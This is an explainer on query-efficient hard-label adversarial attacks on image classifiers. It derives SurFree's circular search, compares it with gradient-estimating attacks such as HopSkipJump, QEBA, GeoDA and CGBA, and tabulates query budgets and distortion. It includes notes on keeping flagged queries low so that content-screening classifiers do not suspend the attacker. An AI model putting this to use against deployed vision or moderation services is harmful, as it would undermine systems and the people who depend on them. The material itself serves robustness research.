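# Geometric searches along planes and circles in hard-label attacks on image classifiers

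## What a hard-label attack sees and what it pays for

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. Methods for making such images differ in how much of the classifier the attacker can observe. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a score-based attack, the attacker has no weights but sees the class probabilities, which shift slightly when the image changes slightly. In a hard-label attack, which many papers call decision-based, the attacker submits an image and gets back only the most probable class. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that deployed systems such as cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often give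 outside users only the final label.

From 2019, the leading hard-label attacks made up for the missing information by using most of their submissions to estimate which way the classifier's decision boundary faces. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, showed that an attack can skip this estimate and search along a circle in one random two-dimensional plane after another. Other attacks based on plane geometry followed, some with the estimate and some without. SurFree is still in use. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) includes it among three hard-label attacks because of its strong results with few submissions.

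### The closest adversarial image

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, an image is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. The attacker starts from an original image *o* that the classifier labels correctly. In an untargeted attack any other label counts as success. In a targeted attack only one label, chosen beforehand, will do. An image that meets the goal is adversarial, and papers record the outcome for a submitted image *z* as a sign:

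φ(*z*) = +1 if *z* is adversarial, and −1 if it is not.

An untargeted attacker also learns which wrong class came back, but the methods discussed here use only the sign. The task is then to

minimise ‖*z* − *o*‖ subject to φ(*z*) = +1.

Distortion here means ‖*z* − *o*‖, the Euclidean (L2) distance between the two images. Dividing it by the square root of 150,528, about 388, and multiplying by 255 gives a typical change per colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A distortion of 10 is a typical change of about 6.6.

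The problem is hard because φ is constant almost everywhere. An attacker who submits an image from deep inside either region learns nothing about the direction or distance of the other. A small move changes the answer only near the decision boundary, the surface that separates images with the original label from adversarial ones. The best solution also lies on this boundary, since an attacker can always move an adversarial image from the interior of its region a little closer to *o*. Most hard-label attacks therefore work from a boundary point, an adversarial image almost exactly on the boundary, and try to replace it with one closer to *o*.

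Targeted attacks, which must produce a specified label, are much harder than untargeted ones. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) attacked a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. After 1,000 submissions, the median distortion was 9.75 for untargeted attacks and 71.99 for targeted ones. They explain that the targeted goal is stricter and that the attack starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class, which can lead it into a poor local minimum. Recent work tries to improve that starting point. *GuidedRay* (2026), for instance, allows the attacker to have several reference images of the target class.

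### Counting queries

In each query, the attacker submits one image and receives one label. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make. Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for keeping it small. Google's vision service at the time accepted 1,800 requests a minute, providers charge for each request, and a system may treat a burst of similar images as fraud. Maho and colleagues describe how the number of queries needed per image fell on ImageNet. Boundary Attack (2018), the first hard-label attack of this kind, needed on the order of a million. HopSkipJump and its successor QEBA needed tens of thousands, and GeoDA (2020) needed thousands. SurFree was designed for budgets of a few hundred to a thousand.

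Counting every query equally is a simplification. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that when a classifier screens for harmful content, each flagged query may get the attacker's account throttled or suspended, while an unflagged one has little consequence. They redesigned existing attacks to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases with far more queries in total. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, adapt both binary search and boundary estimation to queries that are penalized unequally. SurFree and the geometric attacks that followed it count all queries equally, which suits a service that charges per query better than one that looks for abuse.

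### The three-step cycle

HopSkipJump set the pattern that most later attacks either refine or try to avoid. It starts from an adversarial image, however distorted. For an untargeted attack, the attacker gets this image by mixing random noise into the original until the label changes. For a targeted attack, any picture of the target class works.

The cycle starts with a binary search on the straight line between that image and the original. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends still have different outcomes, and repeats. With the stopping threshold that Chen and colleagues set, the search takes about 26 queries for an ImageNet-sized image. The adversarial end of the last interval becomes the boundary point *b*.

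The second step estimates the normal vector *n*, the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at *b*, here taken to point into the adversarial region. The attacker adds many tiny random perturbations *r*ᵢ to *b*, queries each result, and computes

*n̂* = *s* / ‖*s*‖, where *s* = Σ φ(*b* + *r*ᵢ) *r*ᵢ.

The attack sums the perturbations after reversing those that land on the non-adversarial side, so every term points at least slightly into the adversarial region. The components along the boundary are random and tend to cancel, while those along the normal add up. Papers usually call the result "the gradient" because the normal has the same direction as the gradient of the classifier's hidden score margin at *b*. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) states this convention explicitly, but many papers leave it implicit.

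In the third step the attacker moves from *b* along *n̂*. In iteration *t* the attacker first tries a step length equal to the current distortion divided by √*t*, then halves it until the new image is adversarial. This image is usually no closer to the original than *b* was. The distortion falls when the cycle restarts and a binary search towards *o* meets the boundary at a point closer to *o*.

The second step takes most of the queries but gives only a crude estimate of the normal. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, show that for very small perturbations the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is *c*·ρ·√(*N*/*m*). Here *N* is the number of probes, *m* is the number of dimensions the attacker draws them from, ρ is the share of the true gradient's length that lies within those dimensions, and *c* is a constant between 2/π and 1. For 100 probes over all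 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees; 90 degrees would mean no information. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many probes.

QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's cycle but draws the probes from a smaller space, such as the space of low-frequency perturbations, which are built from the slowly varying components of an image. Li and colleagues found that a suitable space with one sixteenth of the dimensions can hold half the gradient's length, which by their formula doubles the cosine without extra queries. A random space of the same size would gain nothing, because ρ, the fraction of the gradient's length that the space holds, would shrink as fast as √*m*.

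In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the third step. Their attack returns to the original image and searches outwards along *n̂* until it meets the boundary. They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of probes among iterations. Early iterations get few probes, when even a rough estimate brings a large improvement, and the number then grows by a constant factor each iteration. That factor was about 1.4 in the configuration that Maho and colleagues tested.

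### Why the distortion curve has plateaus

In a plot of the smallest distortion found so far against the number of queries, the curve falls during binary search. It stays level during probing and drops again only after the last probe, because HopSkipJump places its probes about 1/150,000 of the distortion away from *b*. About half of the probes are adversarial, but none is noticeably closer to the original than *b* is.

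These level stretches are long because HopSkipJump uses 100√*t* probes in iteration *t*, or nearly 2,250 over ten iterations. The ten binary searches take 26 queries each, 260 in total, so close to nine in ten queries are probes. An attacker limited to 500 queries may well run out in the middle of a level stretch, before using the estimate those probes were meant to produce.

Maho and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA from the same starting images and plotted distortion against queries, which made the effect visible as plateaus. The plateaus remained in the average over 350 images because each attack probes on the same schedule for every image. They suggest that earlier papers hid the plateaus by plotting against iterations, but the HopSkipJump paper includes plots of median distortion against queries.

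A plateau can be worthwhile, since a better estimate of the normal may lead to a larger drop. Maho and colleagues argue that the effects of using fewer probes in HopSkipJump roughly offset each other, because each drop is smaller but drops come more often. They then eliminated the probes entirely in SurFree and used the queries to try more directions. In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) reject this conclusion and report better results with an estimated normal than SurFree obtains without one. Which approach works better depends on the query budget and the shape of the boundary.

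### A flat boundary and a single plane

Nearly all of these methods treat the decision boundary near a boundary point *b* as a hyperplane (the high-dimensional equivalent of a flat sheet) with normal *n*. Under this assumption, a nearby image *z* is adversarial exactly when (*z* − *b*)·*n* ≥ 0. SurFree, GeoDA and Tangent Attack all justify the assumption with earlier experiments in which the boundaries of deep networks had low curvature. Rahmati and colleagues note, however, that real boundaries keep some curvature, so even a perfect normal would not point exactly at the closest adversarial image.

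If the assumption holds, the closest adversarial image is the foot of the perpendicular from *o* to the hyperplane. This point lies in the plane that contains *o*, *b* and the direction *n*, so an attacker who knew *n* could find it by searching two dimensions instead of 150,528.

An attacker who doesn't know *n* still has *o* and *b*, which fix one direction of the search plane. Any second direction gives a valid plane. A flat boundary cuts that plane in a straight line through *b*, and the best point in the plane is the point on that line nearest to *o*. Other planes contain closer boundary points unless this one contains the true normal, so the attack moves to the new point and picks another plane.

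### Two kinds of "geometric" attack

The attacks that search in such planes differ in where they get the second direction, but this is not clear from the terms used in the literature. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes its Tangent Attack as geometric, and the G in CGBA stands for "geometric". Both attacks begin each iteration with a batch of random probes to estimate the normal, as HopSkipJump does. *Triangle Attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses triangles and the law of sines, and uses no queries to estimate a normal. Tangent Attack and Triangle Attack are both abbreviated "TA".

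| Attack | Second direction of the search plane | Queries spent on a normal | Search within the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | random | none | along a circle through *o* and *b* |
| Triangle Attack | random | none | at the third corner of a series of triangles |
| Tangent Attack | estimated normal | a batch per iteration | jump to a tangent point, then binary search towards *o* |
| CGBA | estimated normal | a batch per iteration | along a semicircular path from *b* towards *o* |
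| CDBA | estimated normal | a batch per iteration | semicircular path, then a second path that allows for curvature |

SurFree and CGBA are the most similar attacks in the table, but they fall on opposite sides of the divide. Sun (2025), who introduced CDBA in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, observes that the two search the same semicircular path and differ only in the choice of plane. The choice of plane determines whether the distortion curve has plateaus.

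*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates random-search attacks, such as SurFree and Triangle Attack, from attacks based on a normal vector, such as HopSkipJump, QEBA, GeoDA and CGBA. The first group also includes Sign-OPT, which does estimate a gradient, but of a different function, the distance to the boundary along a given direction. All of these attacks use randomness, so classifying them by what they use their queries for is more reliable than classifying them by whether they use randomness.

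### A worked example: 10 units away, 6 at best

One numerical example is enough to compare the searches. The original image *o* is at the origin of the search plane, and the current adversarial image *b* is at (10, 0). The boundary is a straight line through *b*, and its nearest point to *o* is 6 units away.

These two distances determine the rest of the geometry, up to a reflection in the horizontal axis. The origin, *b* and the nearest point form a right-angled triangle with sides 6, 8 and 10. The angle ψ between the normal and the horizontal axis satisfies cos ψ = 6/10, so ψ is about 53.1 degrees. If we choose the upper of the two mirror images, the normal is (0.6, 0.8), the boundary is the line 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* = 6, and the nearest point is (3.6, 4.8). Every point on or beyond the line is adversarial. The best step in this plane cuts the distortion by 40 percent, from 10 to 6.

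The attacker knows only the distance of 10. It doesn't know the angle or the angle's sign, which determines whether the boundary comes closer above the axis or below it. Moving from *b* straight towards *o* fails because that path immediately leaves the adversarial region.

The example overstates what an attacker who draws planes at random would usually gain. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given normal, so a single random plane will rarely let the attacker reduce the distortion by 40 percent. The example also relies heavily on the assumption that the boundary is flat. The nearest point lies 8 units from *b*, so the boundary has to stay straight over a distance almost as long as the distortion itself, although the attacker has located it at only one point.

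## SurFree's circle: why it is the best path in a random plane

For SurFree, in 2020, Maho and colleagues took the idea of searching in random directions from Boundary Attack and from John Earl's 2007 attack on digital watermarks, which are hidden marks in images. A watermark detector, like a hard-label classifier, returns only a decision. Neither earlier attack worked out where to look after drawing a direction. Maho and colleagues derived which images in the search plane are most likely to be adversarial when the attacker knows nothing about the tilt of the boundary.

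### One unknown angle

Let *d* = ‖*b* − *o*‖ be the current distortion and *u* = (*b* − *o*)/*d* the unit vector that points from the original image to the boundary point. The attacker draws a random direction, removes any part of it parallel to *u*, and rescales the rest to a unit vector *v*. Every image in the search plane then has the form

*z*(α, θ) = *o* + *d*(1 − α)(cos θ · *u* + sin θ · *v*).

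Here θ is the angle at *o* between the new image and *b*, and α is the fraction by which the distortion falls if the new image is adversarial. The new image is *b* when α = 0 and θ = 0, and it is *o* when α = 1, for any θ.

The normal of the boundary line within the plane is *n* = cos ψ · *u* + sin ψ · *v*, where ψ is the angle the attacker doesn't know. Since *o* is on the non-adversarial side, ψ must be between −90 and 90 degrees. Putting *z*(α, θ) into the test for a flat boundary, (*z* − *b*)·*n* ≥ 0, gives

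(1 − α) cos(θ − ψ) ≥ cos ψ.

Expanding the left side and dividing by cos ψ, which is positive, turns this into

*g*(α, θ) = [1 − (1 − α) cos θ] / [(1 − α) |sin θ|] ≤ |tan ψ|,

with the further requirement that θ and ψ have the same sign. The attacker's choices are now all on the left and the unknown angle is alone on the right. Maho and colleagues themselves call this separation a surprise.

If *o* and *b* lie on a horizontal axis, *g* is the horizontal distance that the straight line from *b* to *z* covers towards *o* for each unit of height. The boundary line covers |tan ψ| per unit of height, which is 1.33 in the worked example. An image on the correct side of the axis is adversarial when the line from *b* to it leans towards *o* no more than the boundary does.

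The formula leaves out θ = 0, the straight path towards *o*, which always fails. If ψ = 0, the boundary is perpendicular to the line from *o* to *b*, so *b* is already the closest adversarial image in this plane and the attacker needs another direction.

### The least demanding image at each distance

Suppose the attacker wants to cut the distortion by a given fraction α. All the images that would do so lie at the same distance from *o* and differ only in θ. The best one to query is the one with the smallest *g*, because it is adversarial for the widest range of boundaries. For θ between 0 and 180 degrees, the derivative of *g* with respect to θ has the same sign as (1 − α) − cos θ. It is negative at small angles and positive at large ones, so *g* is smallest where

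cos θ = 1 − α.

At that angle *g* equals tan θ. The other side of the axis gives the mirror image of this result.

In the worked example, an attacker at distance 10 who wants to reach distance 8 should try θ = 36.9 degrees, since cos 36.9° = 0.8. The image at that angle and distance is adversarial whenever ψ is at least 36.9 degrees. Also at distance 8, an image at θ = 20 degrees needs ψ to be at least 42.2 degrees, and one at θ = 60 degrees needs ψ to be at least 40.9 degrees.

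Any flat boundary that makes some other image at distance 8 on this side adversarial also makes the image at 36.9 degrees adversarial. The image at 36.9 degrees is therefore at least as good a choice as any of the others, and the attacker doesn't have to guess how likely different values of ψ are.

Substituting cos θ for 1 − α leaves a path with a single parameter:

*z*\*(θ) = *o* + *d* cos θ (cos θ · *u* + sin θ · *v*).

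Its coordinates along *u* and *v* are *d* cos²θ and *d* cos θ sin θ, which equal (*d*/2)(1 + cos 2θ) and (*d*/2) sin 2θ. These describe a circle of radius *d*/2 around the midpoint between *o* and *b*. The path runs from *b* at θ = 0 to *o* at θ = ±90 degrees, so there is one semicircular path on each side of the axis.

Thales' theorem gives the same circle without calculus. The point on the boundary line closest to *o* is the foot *p* of the perpendicular from *o*, so the triangle with corners *o*, *p* and *b* has a right angle at *p*. By the converse of Thales' theorem, *p* lies on the circle whose diameter joins *o* and *b*. Changing the boundary's tilt only moves *p* along this circle, so an attacker who doesn't know the tilt can ignore the rest of the plane.

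### A single switch, at the best point

If θ has the right sign, an image on the circle is adversarial exactly when |θ| ≤ |ψ|. Along the circle from *b* to *o*, the images are adversarial until θ reaches ψ and non-adversarial after that. This change happens only once because tan θ increases between 0 and 90 degrees or, geometrically, because a straight line through *b* can cross the circle at only one other point. If θ has the wrong sign, every image after *b* is non-adversarial.

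Because there is only one switch, the attacker can find it by binary search over the angle. Other paths don't always allow this. If the attacker in the example kept the distance at 8 and varied only the angle, the images would be adversarial from 11.7 to 94.5 degrees and non-adversarial on either side. An attacker who queried one angle on each side of that range would get two non-adversarial answers and couldn't tell from them that there were adversarial images in between.

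The distortion is also lowest at the switch. An image at angle θ on the circle is at distance *d* cos θ from *o*, which falls as θ grows, so the last adversarial image is the closest one. This image is at θ = ψ and coincides with *p*, so the search ends at the best point in the whole plane, at distance *d* cos ψ from *o*. The distortion has fallen by the fraction 1 − cos ψ.

With *d* = 10 and ψ = 53.1 degrees, the query at 30 degrees is the image at (7.5, 4.33), which is 8.66 from *o*. It is adversarial because 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 4.33 = 7.96, which is more than 6. At −30 degrees the sum is only 1.04, so that query fails. At 60 degrees the image would be at distance 5, but the sum is 4.96, so it fails too. The image therefore stops being adversarial somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees. Queries at 45 and 52.5 degrees are both adversarial and reduce the distance to 7.07 and then 6.09. Further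 halvings approach (3.6, 4.8), which is at distance 6. The attacker has to try both sides of the axis to find out which one to use, which takes a few queries per plane.

### From one plane to all dimensions

To follow the distortion from plane to plane, let *N* be the unit normal of the flat boundary in the full space of *D* = 150,528 dimensions, and let *d*\* be the distance from *o* to the closest adversarial image. The in-plane normal *n* is the projection of *N* onto the search plane, rescaled to length 1.

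After the first search the new boundary point lies in the direction *n* from *o*. That direction becomes the new *u*, and the attacker pairs it with a fresh *v* perpendicular to everything used so far. Maho and colleagues follow this process through a complete set of perpendicular directions *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₍*D*−1₎, with an angle ψₖ for each plane. Each search multiplies the distortion by cos ψₖ. The product of the cosines still to come measures how well the current direction *u*ₖ lines up with the normal:

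*N*·*u*ₖ = cos ψₖ × cos ψₖ₊₁ × … × cos ψ₍*D*−1₎.

Every search removes one factor from the product, and since no factor exceeds 1, the alignment never gets worse. After the search in the last direction, no factors remain, so *u* equals *N* and the distortion is *d*\*. If the boundary is flat and each binary search is exact, SurFree therefore reaches the closest adversarial image after one pass through the basis.

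Adding a second direction *v*₂ with ψ₂ = 60 degrees extends the worked example to three dimensions. The first search reduces the distortion from 10 to 6, and the second reduces it from 6 to 3. The final distortion equals the initial distortion of 10 multiplied by the initial alignment, which was 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The order of the directions affects how quickly the distortion falls, but not its final value. Searching along *v*₂ first would reduce the distortion from 10 to 3.27 in one step. Maho and colleagues note that the ideal order starts with the largest angles, but an attacker who hasn't estimated *N* can't know which directions those are.

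### What each direction adds

The cosines hide how much an individual direction is worth, because each angle depends on the searches before it. A change of variable removes this dependence. For a flat boundary *N*·*u* = *d*\*/*d*, and within the plane tan ψ = (*N*·*v*)/(*N*·*u*). The new distortion is *d*′ = *d* cos ψ, so 1/*d*′² = (1 + tan²ψ)/*d*², which gives

1/*d*′² = 1/*d*² + (*N*·*v*)²/*d*\*².

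Each direction adds a fixed amount to 1/*d*², and that amount depends only on how much of the normal lies along that direction. In the three-dimensional example, *N* has components 0.3, 0.4 and 0.866 along *u*₁, *v*₁ and *v*₂. The sum 1/100 + 0.16/9 + 0.75/9 is 1/9, which matches the final distance of 3.

The formula also follows from a right triangle whose corners are *o* and the points where the boundary crosses the *u* and *v* axes. The two sides that meet at *o* have lengths *d* and *d*\*/|*N*·*v*|. The new distortion is the triangle's height measured from *o*, and the inverse square of that height is the sum of the inverse squares of these two lengths. In the first plane of the example, the lengths are 10 and 7.5, and the height is 6.

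Random directions contribute very little by this measure. The squared components of *N* over *D* perpendicular directions sum to 1, so the average squared component along a random direction is about 1/*D*. A typical component is therefore about 1/√*D*, here 1/388, so the boundary crosses the *v* axis about 388 times as far away as the closest adversarial image. If the attacker is at 20 times the minimum distance, ψ is about 3 degrees and the search reduces the distortion by 0.13 percent.

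The table applies the additive law to longer runs. Each entry gives the distortion as a multiple of *d*\*, starting from 20. The figures were calculated from the flat-boundary model, assuming exact searches and average random directions, not measured on a classifier.

| Directions searched | Normal anywhere in 150,528 dimensions | Normal entirely within 7,500 known dimensions | Half the normal's length within 9,408 known dimensions |
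|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 17.8 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| 300 | 14.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| all | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the full space, 300 directions reduce the distortion by only a quarter, from 20 to about 15. The result varies little between runs, because a sum of 300 random contributions varies by about 8 percent. Roughly two runs in three would end between 14.7 and 15.2. Halving the distortion to 10 takes about 1,130 directions, and reaching twice the minimum takes about 37,000. Each direction requires several queries.

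The gains shrink as the attack progresses. One random direction reduces the distortion by a fraction of about *d*²/(2*D* *d*\*²), so the fractional reduction at 5 times the minimum distortion is a sixteenth of that at 20 times. A method that follows this law slows down long before it reaches the closest adversarial image.

The distortion falls much faster if the attacker knows a smaller space that contains the normal. If that space has 7,500 dimensions, an average direction contributes twenty times as much as in the full space, and 300 directions bring the distortion down to 4.9 times the minimum. The last column uses the more modest figures that Li and colleagues reported for QEBA. With these figures, each direction contributes four times as much as in the full space, but the distortion cannot fall below about twice the minimum because the smaller space contains only part of the normal.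 Maho and colleagues expect that restricting their search to low-frequency directions would likewise reduce the distortion faster but stop it from falling as far.

A theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) independently supports the calculation. It concerns an attacker who searches perfectly, but only within a random *m*-dimensional subspace through the original image. If the boundary is flat, the closest adversarial image in that subspace is about √(*D*/*m*) times as far from the original as the closest one overall. When *m* is one percent of *D*, this factor is 10. The additive law gives the same factor for *m* random directions and no starting image, since their contributions sum to *m*/(*D* *d*\*²).

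For 300 directions in 150,528 dimensions, the factor is 22.4. The first boundary point adds another direction, along which the boundary is 20 times the minimum distance away. A right-angled triangle with legs of 22.4 and 20 has a height of 14.9 above its hypotenuse, which agrees with the table. For 7,500 dimensions, the legs are 5 and 20 and the height is 4.9.

Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to curved boundaries, but only where the curvature is small. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most sharply bent point. For a random subspace of 300 dimensions in an ImageNet-sized space, their condition requires this radius to be at least about 3,100 times the minimum distance. The condition is sufficient, so the estimate may also hold for more strongly curved boundaries. The factors they measured on several deep networks were close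 to the predicted ones, which is some evidence that the flat model gives the right order of magnitude for real classifiers.

### The link to coordinate descent

Coordinate descent minimises a function of many variables by adjusting them one at a time. Maho and colleagues describe SurFree as coordinate descent on a random basis, where the search in each plane counts as one adjustment. One pass through the basis is enough if the boundary is flat, because no later search undoes an earlier gain. On a curved boundary the normal changes from place to place, so a direction already searched may become useful again.

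Maho and colleagues state that cycling through the basis several times ensures convergence to a local minimum if the boundary is smooth and convex. They cite Nesterov's *Efficiency of coordinate descent methods on huge-scale optimization problems* (2010). Nesterov's theorem, however, assumes that the variable is chosen at random at every step. He remarks in the same paper that convergence is difficult to prove for cycling in a fixed order, and that the rate is almost impossible to estimate.

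Later work partly closed this gap. *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Wright, 2015), a survey, gives a convergence bound for cyclic search on smooth convex functions that is weaker than the bound for random choice by roughly a factor of *n*, the number of variables. In Wright's tests on quadratic functions, cyclic search was sometimes more than ten times slower than random choice. Shuffling the variables and using each once per pass tended to be fastest, though rarely by more than a factor of two. SurFree's fresh perpendicular directions most resemble this shuffled version.

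Even with the cyclic bound, the theory doesn't carry over directly. Nesterov and Wright prove these bounds for a convex function that the method can minimise over the whole space. SurFree moves along circles and minimises a distance while keeping the image adversarial. A proof would have to connect the two problems, which Maho and colleagues don't do.

It also matters which side of the boundary is convex. If the adversarial region is convex, it contains exactly one point closest to *o*, and the distance to *o* has no other local minima. But the convex region may be the one that keeps the original label. If that region is shaped like a box with rounded corners and *o* is inside it, each face can have its own local minimum, so the attack may settle on a face much further away than the nearest one.

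The regions on either side of a deep network's decision boundary need not be convex. Wright describes Powell's example of a non-convex function of three variables on which cyclic search with exact minimisation circles forever near six corners of a cube and never approaches the two optimal corners. Small changes to the function break the cycle, and Wright expects random choice to escape it within a few steps. The example rules out a general guarantee for cyclic search but gives little indication of how often a randomised attack would get stuck.

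On any smooth boundary, the circle still leads to adversarial images closer to *o* than *b* is, unless ψ = 0. The circle leaves *b* in the direction *v* or its opposite, and one of these points into the adversarial region, so a short enough arc on that side is adversarial. However, a curved boundary can cross the circle more than once, and the crossing that binary search finds may not be the closest adversarial image in the plane. In that case, SurFree still reduces the distance to *o*, but not to the minimum in the plane, as it would with a flat boundary.

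### Does the missing gradient cost anything?

Maho and colleagues also use the link to compare SurFree with gradient-estimating attacks. They note that random coordinate descent converges at essentially the same rate as the worst case of ordinary gradient descent, and that estimating a gradient from labels takes more queries than searching one plane. They call these arguments conflicting and worth investigating. As stated, though, both favour SurFree, because it would need about as many steps and fewer queries per step.

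The conflict appears when gradient descent does better than its worst case. Wright compares the two bounds on the remaining error after *k* steps:

- random coordinate descent: 2*n* *L*ₘₐₓ *R*²/*k*
- gradient descent: 2*L* *R*²/*k*

*R* is the size of the region in which the search starts. *L* limits how fast the gradient can change over a move in any direction, while *L*ₘₐₓ limits how fast one component can change when only its own variable moves. The bounds are equal when *L* takes its largest possible value, *n* *L*ₘₐₓ. Wright says the two constants are more typically of similar size, in which case the bound for coordinate descent is worse by a factor of *n* because it uses only partial information.

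If the boundary is flat, an attacker who knows *N* needs only one plane, while one who draws perpendicular directions at random generally needs all 150,527 of them. Gradient-estimating attacks have only a rough estimate of *N*, so neither bound applies to them, and comparing them with SurFree requires experiments.

The query budget also limits the relevance of the convergence claim. With a thousand queries and several per direction, SurFree covers less than one percent of a single pass through the full basis, so a guarantee that holds after several passes does not apply. At such budgets, its success depends on how much of the normal its first few hundred directions capture, so the way it draws those directions matters at least as much as the circle.

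## SurFree as a working attack and how it performed

The circle determines where to search within a plane, but not how to choose the plane or when to abandon it. Maho and colleagues use simple rules and a few fixed numbers for both decisions.

### One iteration

SurFree gets its first boundary point in the same way as HopSkipJump. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random perturbation, subtract the parts of it that lie along *u* or along any of the last 100 directions, and rescale the rest to length 1. This is the new direction *v*.
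2. Query the images on the circle at angles θₘₐₓ, −θₘₐₓ, ⅔θₘₐₓ, −⅔θₘₐₓ, ⅓θₘₐₓ and −⅓θₘₐₓ, in that order, and stop at the first adversarial one. θₘₐₓ starts at 30 degrees, so the first direction gets tests at 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees.
3. If all six fail, multiply θₘₐₓ by 0.98 and return to step 1.
4. If one succeeds, run a binary search between that angle and the next larger one on the same side, with at most ten halvings. The last adversarial image becomes the new boundary point. Divide θₘₐₓ by 0.98 and return to step 1.

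The defaults, which Maho and colleagues set empirically, are *T* = 3 angles on each side, a starting angle of 30 degrees, a decay of 0.02 and a memory of 100 directions. Their printed pseudocode treats a success at the sixth angle as a failure. This looks like a mistake, because the attack described in the accompanying text accepts the first adversarial image it finds.

A failed direction uses six queries. A successful one uses one to six queries to find a working angle and up to ten more for the binary search, so 16 at most. The search usually ends sooner because it stops once the remaining range is below 1 percent of the current distortion *d*. Two images 10 degrees apart on the circle are 0.17*d* apart, so if "range" means the distance between the two end images, five halvings are enough and an early success takes 6 to 11 queries.

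In the running example the boundary's angle ψ is 53.1 degrees. If *v* points upwards, the first query, at 30 degrees, is adversarial, and SurFree starts a binary search between 30 and 40 degrees. Every image up to 53.1 degrees is adversarial, so each halving raises the lower end and the search converges to 40 degrees. The first step ends at a distance of 10 cos 40° = 7.66, although the best point in the plane is at 6. With the early stop after five halvings, it ends at 39.7 degrees and a distance of 7.70.

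This shortfall occurs only when the largest angle, 30 degrees, succeeds, because SurFree has queried nothing beyond it. When 20 or 10 degrees succeeds, the next larger angle has already failed, so the last adversarial image must lie between the two. SurFree can't recover the remaining 13 degrees in the next iteration, because the next direction is perpendicular to both the new *u* and the old *v*, and therefore to the whole old plane. It can't recover them at least until the old direction drops off the list of 100.

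### Small angles and failed directions

SurFree more often has the opposite problem. For a direction drawn from all 150,528 dimensions at 20 times the minimum distortion, ψ is typically only about 3 degrees, but the smallest angle SurFree tests at first is 10 degrees. Nearly every such direction therefore fails until θₘₐₓ decreases.

One success cancels the effect of one failure on θₘₐₓ, so θₘₐₓ drifts towards the value at which half of the directions succeed, which is about 6 degrees in this example. To get there from 30 degrees, the attack needs about 80 more failures than successes, or at least 480 queries. This is an estimate from the flat-boundary model, but it shows that weak directions do harm beyond their small gains, because they also use up queries while θₘₐₓ falls.

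Once half of the directions succeed, testing a direction takes six to eight queries on average, so 1,000 queries are enough to test roughly 125 to 165 directions.

The order of the six tests also adds queries, because the largest angle comes first. On a flat boundary, if the images at 10 and −10 degrees both fail, those at 20 and 30 degrees on either side must fail too, so two queries would be enough to reject the direction. Starting with the largest angle helps when one of the first queries succeeds, which is most likely early in an attack. It can also help on a curved boundary, where a larger angle may succeed even though a smaller one fails.

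### Drawing directions that resemble the image

SurFree restricts its perturbations using a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, some varying slowly across the image and others quickly. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. QEBA and GeoDA transform the whole image at once, while SurFree cuts it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG does, and transforms each block separately. Each SurFree coefficient therefore corresponds to one frequency in one part of the image.

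To make a perturbation, SurFree gives each coefficient in the lower-frequency half a random value of −1, 0 or 1 and sets the other half to zero. It multiplies each random value by tanh|*X*|, where *X* is the same coefficient in the original image, and transforms the result back into pixels. Because tanh|*X*| is close to |*X*| for small coefficients and levels off at 1 for large ones, the perturbation is strong where the image has strong detail and weak in smooth areas, where people would notice it more easily.

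Maho and colleagues compared several ways of drawing directions on ImageNet. The table gives the mean distortion after 100 and 1,000 queries.

| Directions drawn from | Share of coefficients kept | Multiplier | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixels | all | none | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| whole-image DCT | 50% | none | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| whole-image DCT | 25% | none | 32.08 | 21.23 |
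| 8 × 8 block DCT | 50% | none | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| 8 × 8 block DCT | 25% | none | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| 8 × 8 block DCT | 50% | size of coefficient | 20.11 | 11.96 |
| 8 × 8 block DCT | 25% | size of coefficient | 20.29 | 12.22 |
| 8 × 8 block DCT (SurFree's choice) | 50% | tanh of size | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| 8 × 8 block DCT | 25% | tanh of size | 18.20 | 10.61 |

The chosen method cuts the distortion at 1,000 queries from 17.20 to 10.22, mostly by switching to blocks. Shaping the perturbation with tanh lowers the distortion by about 2 units at 100 queries but only half a unit at 1,000. Multiplying by the coefficients' size instead does worse than no shaping, because in images with sharp edges a few very large coefficients take up most of the perturbation.

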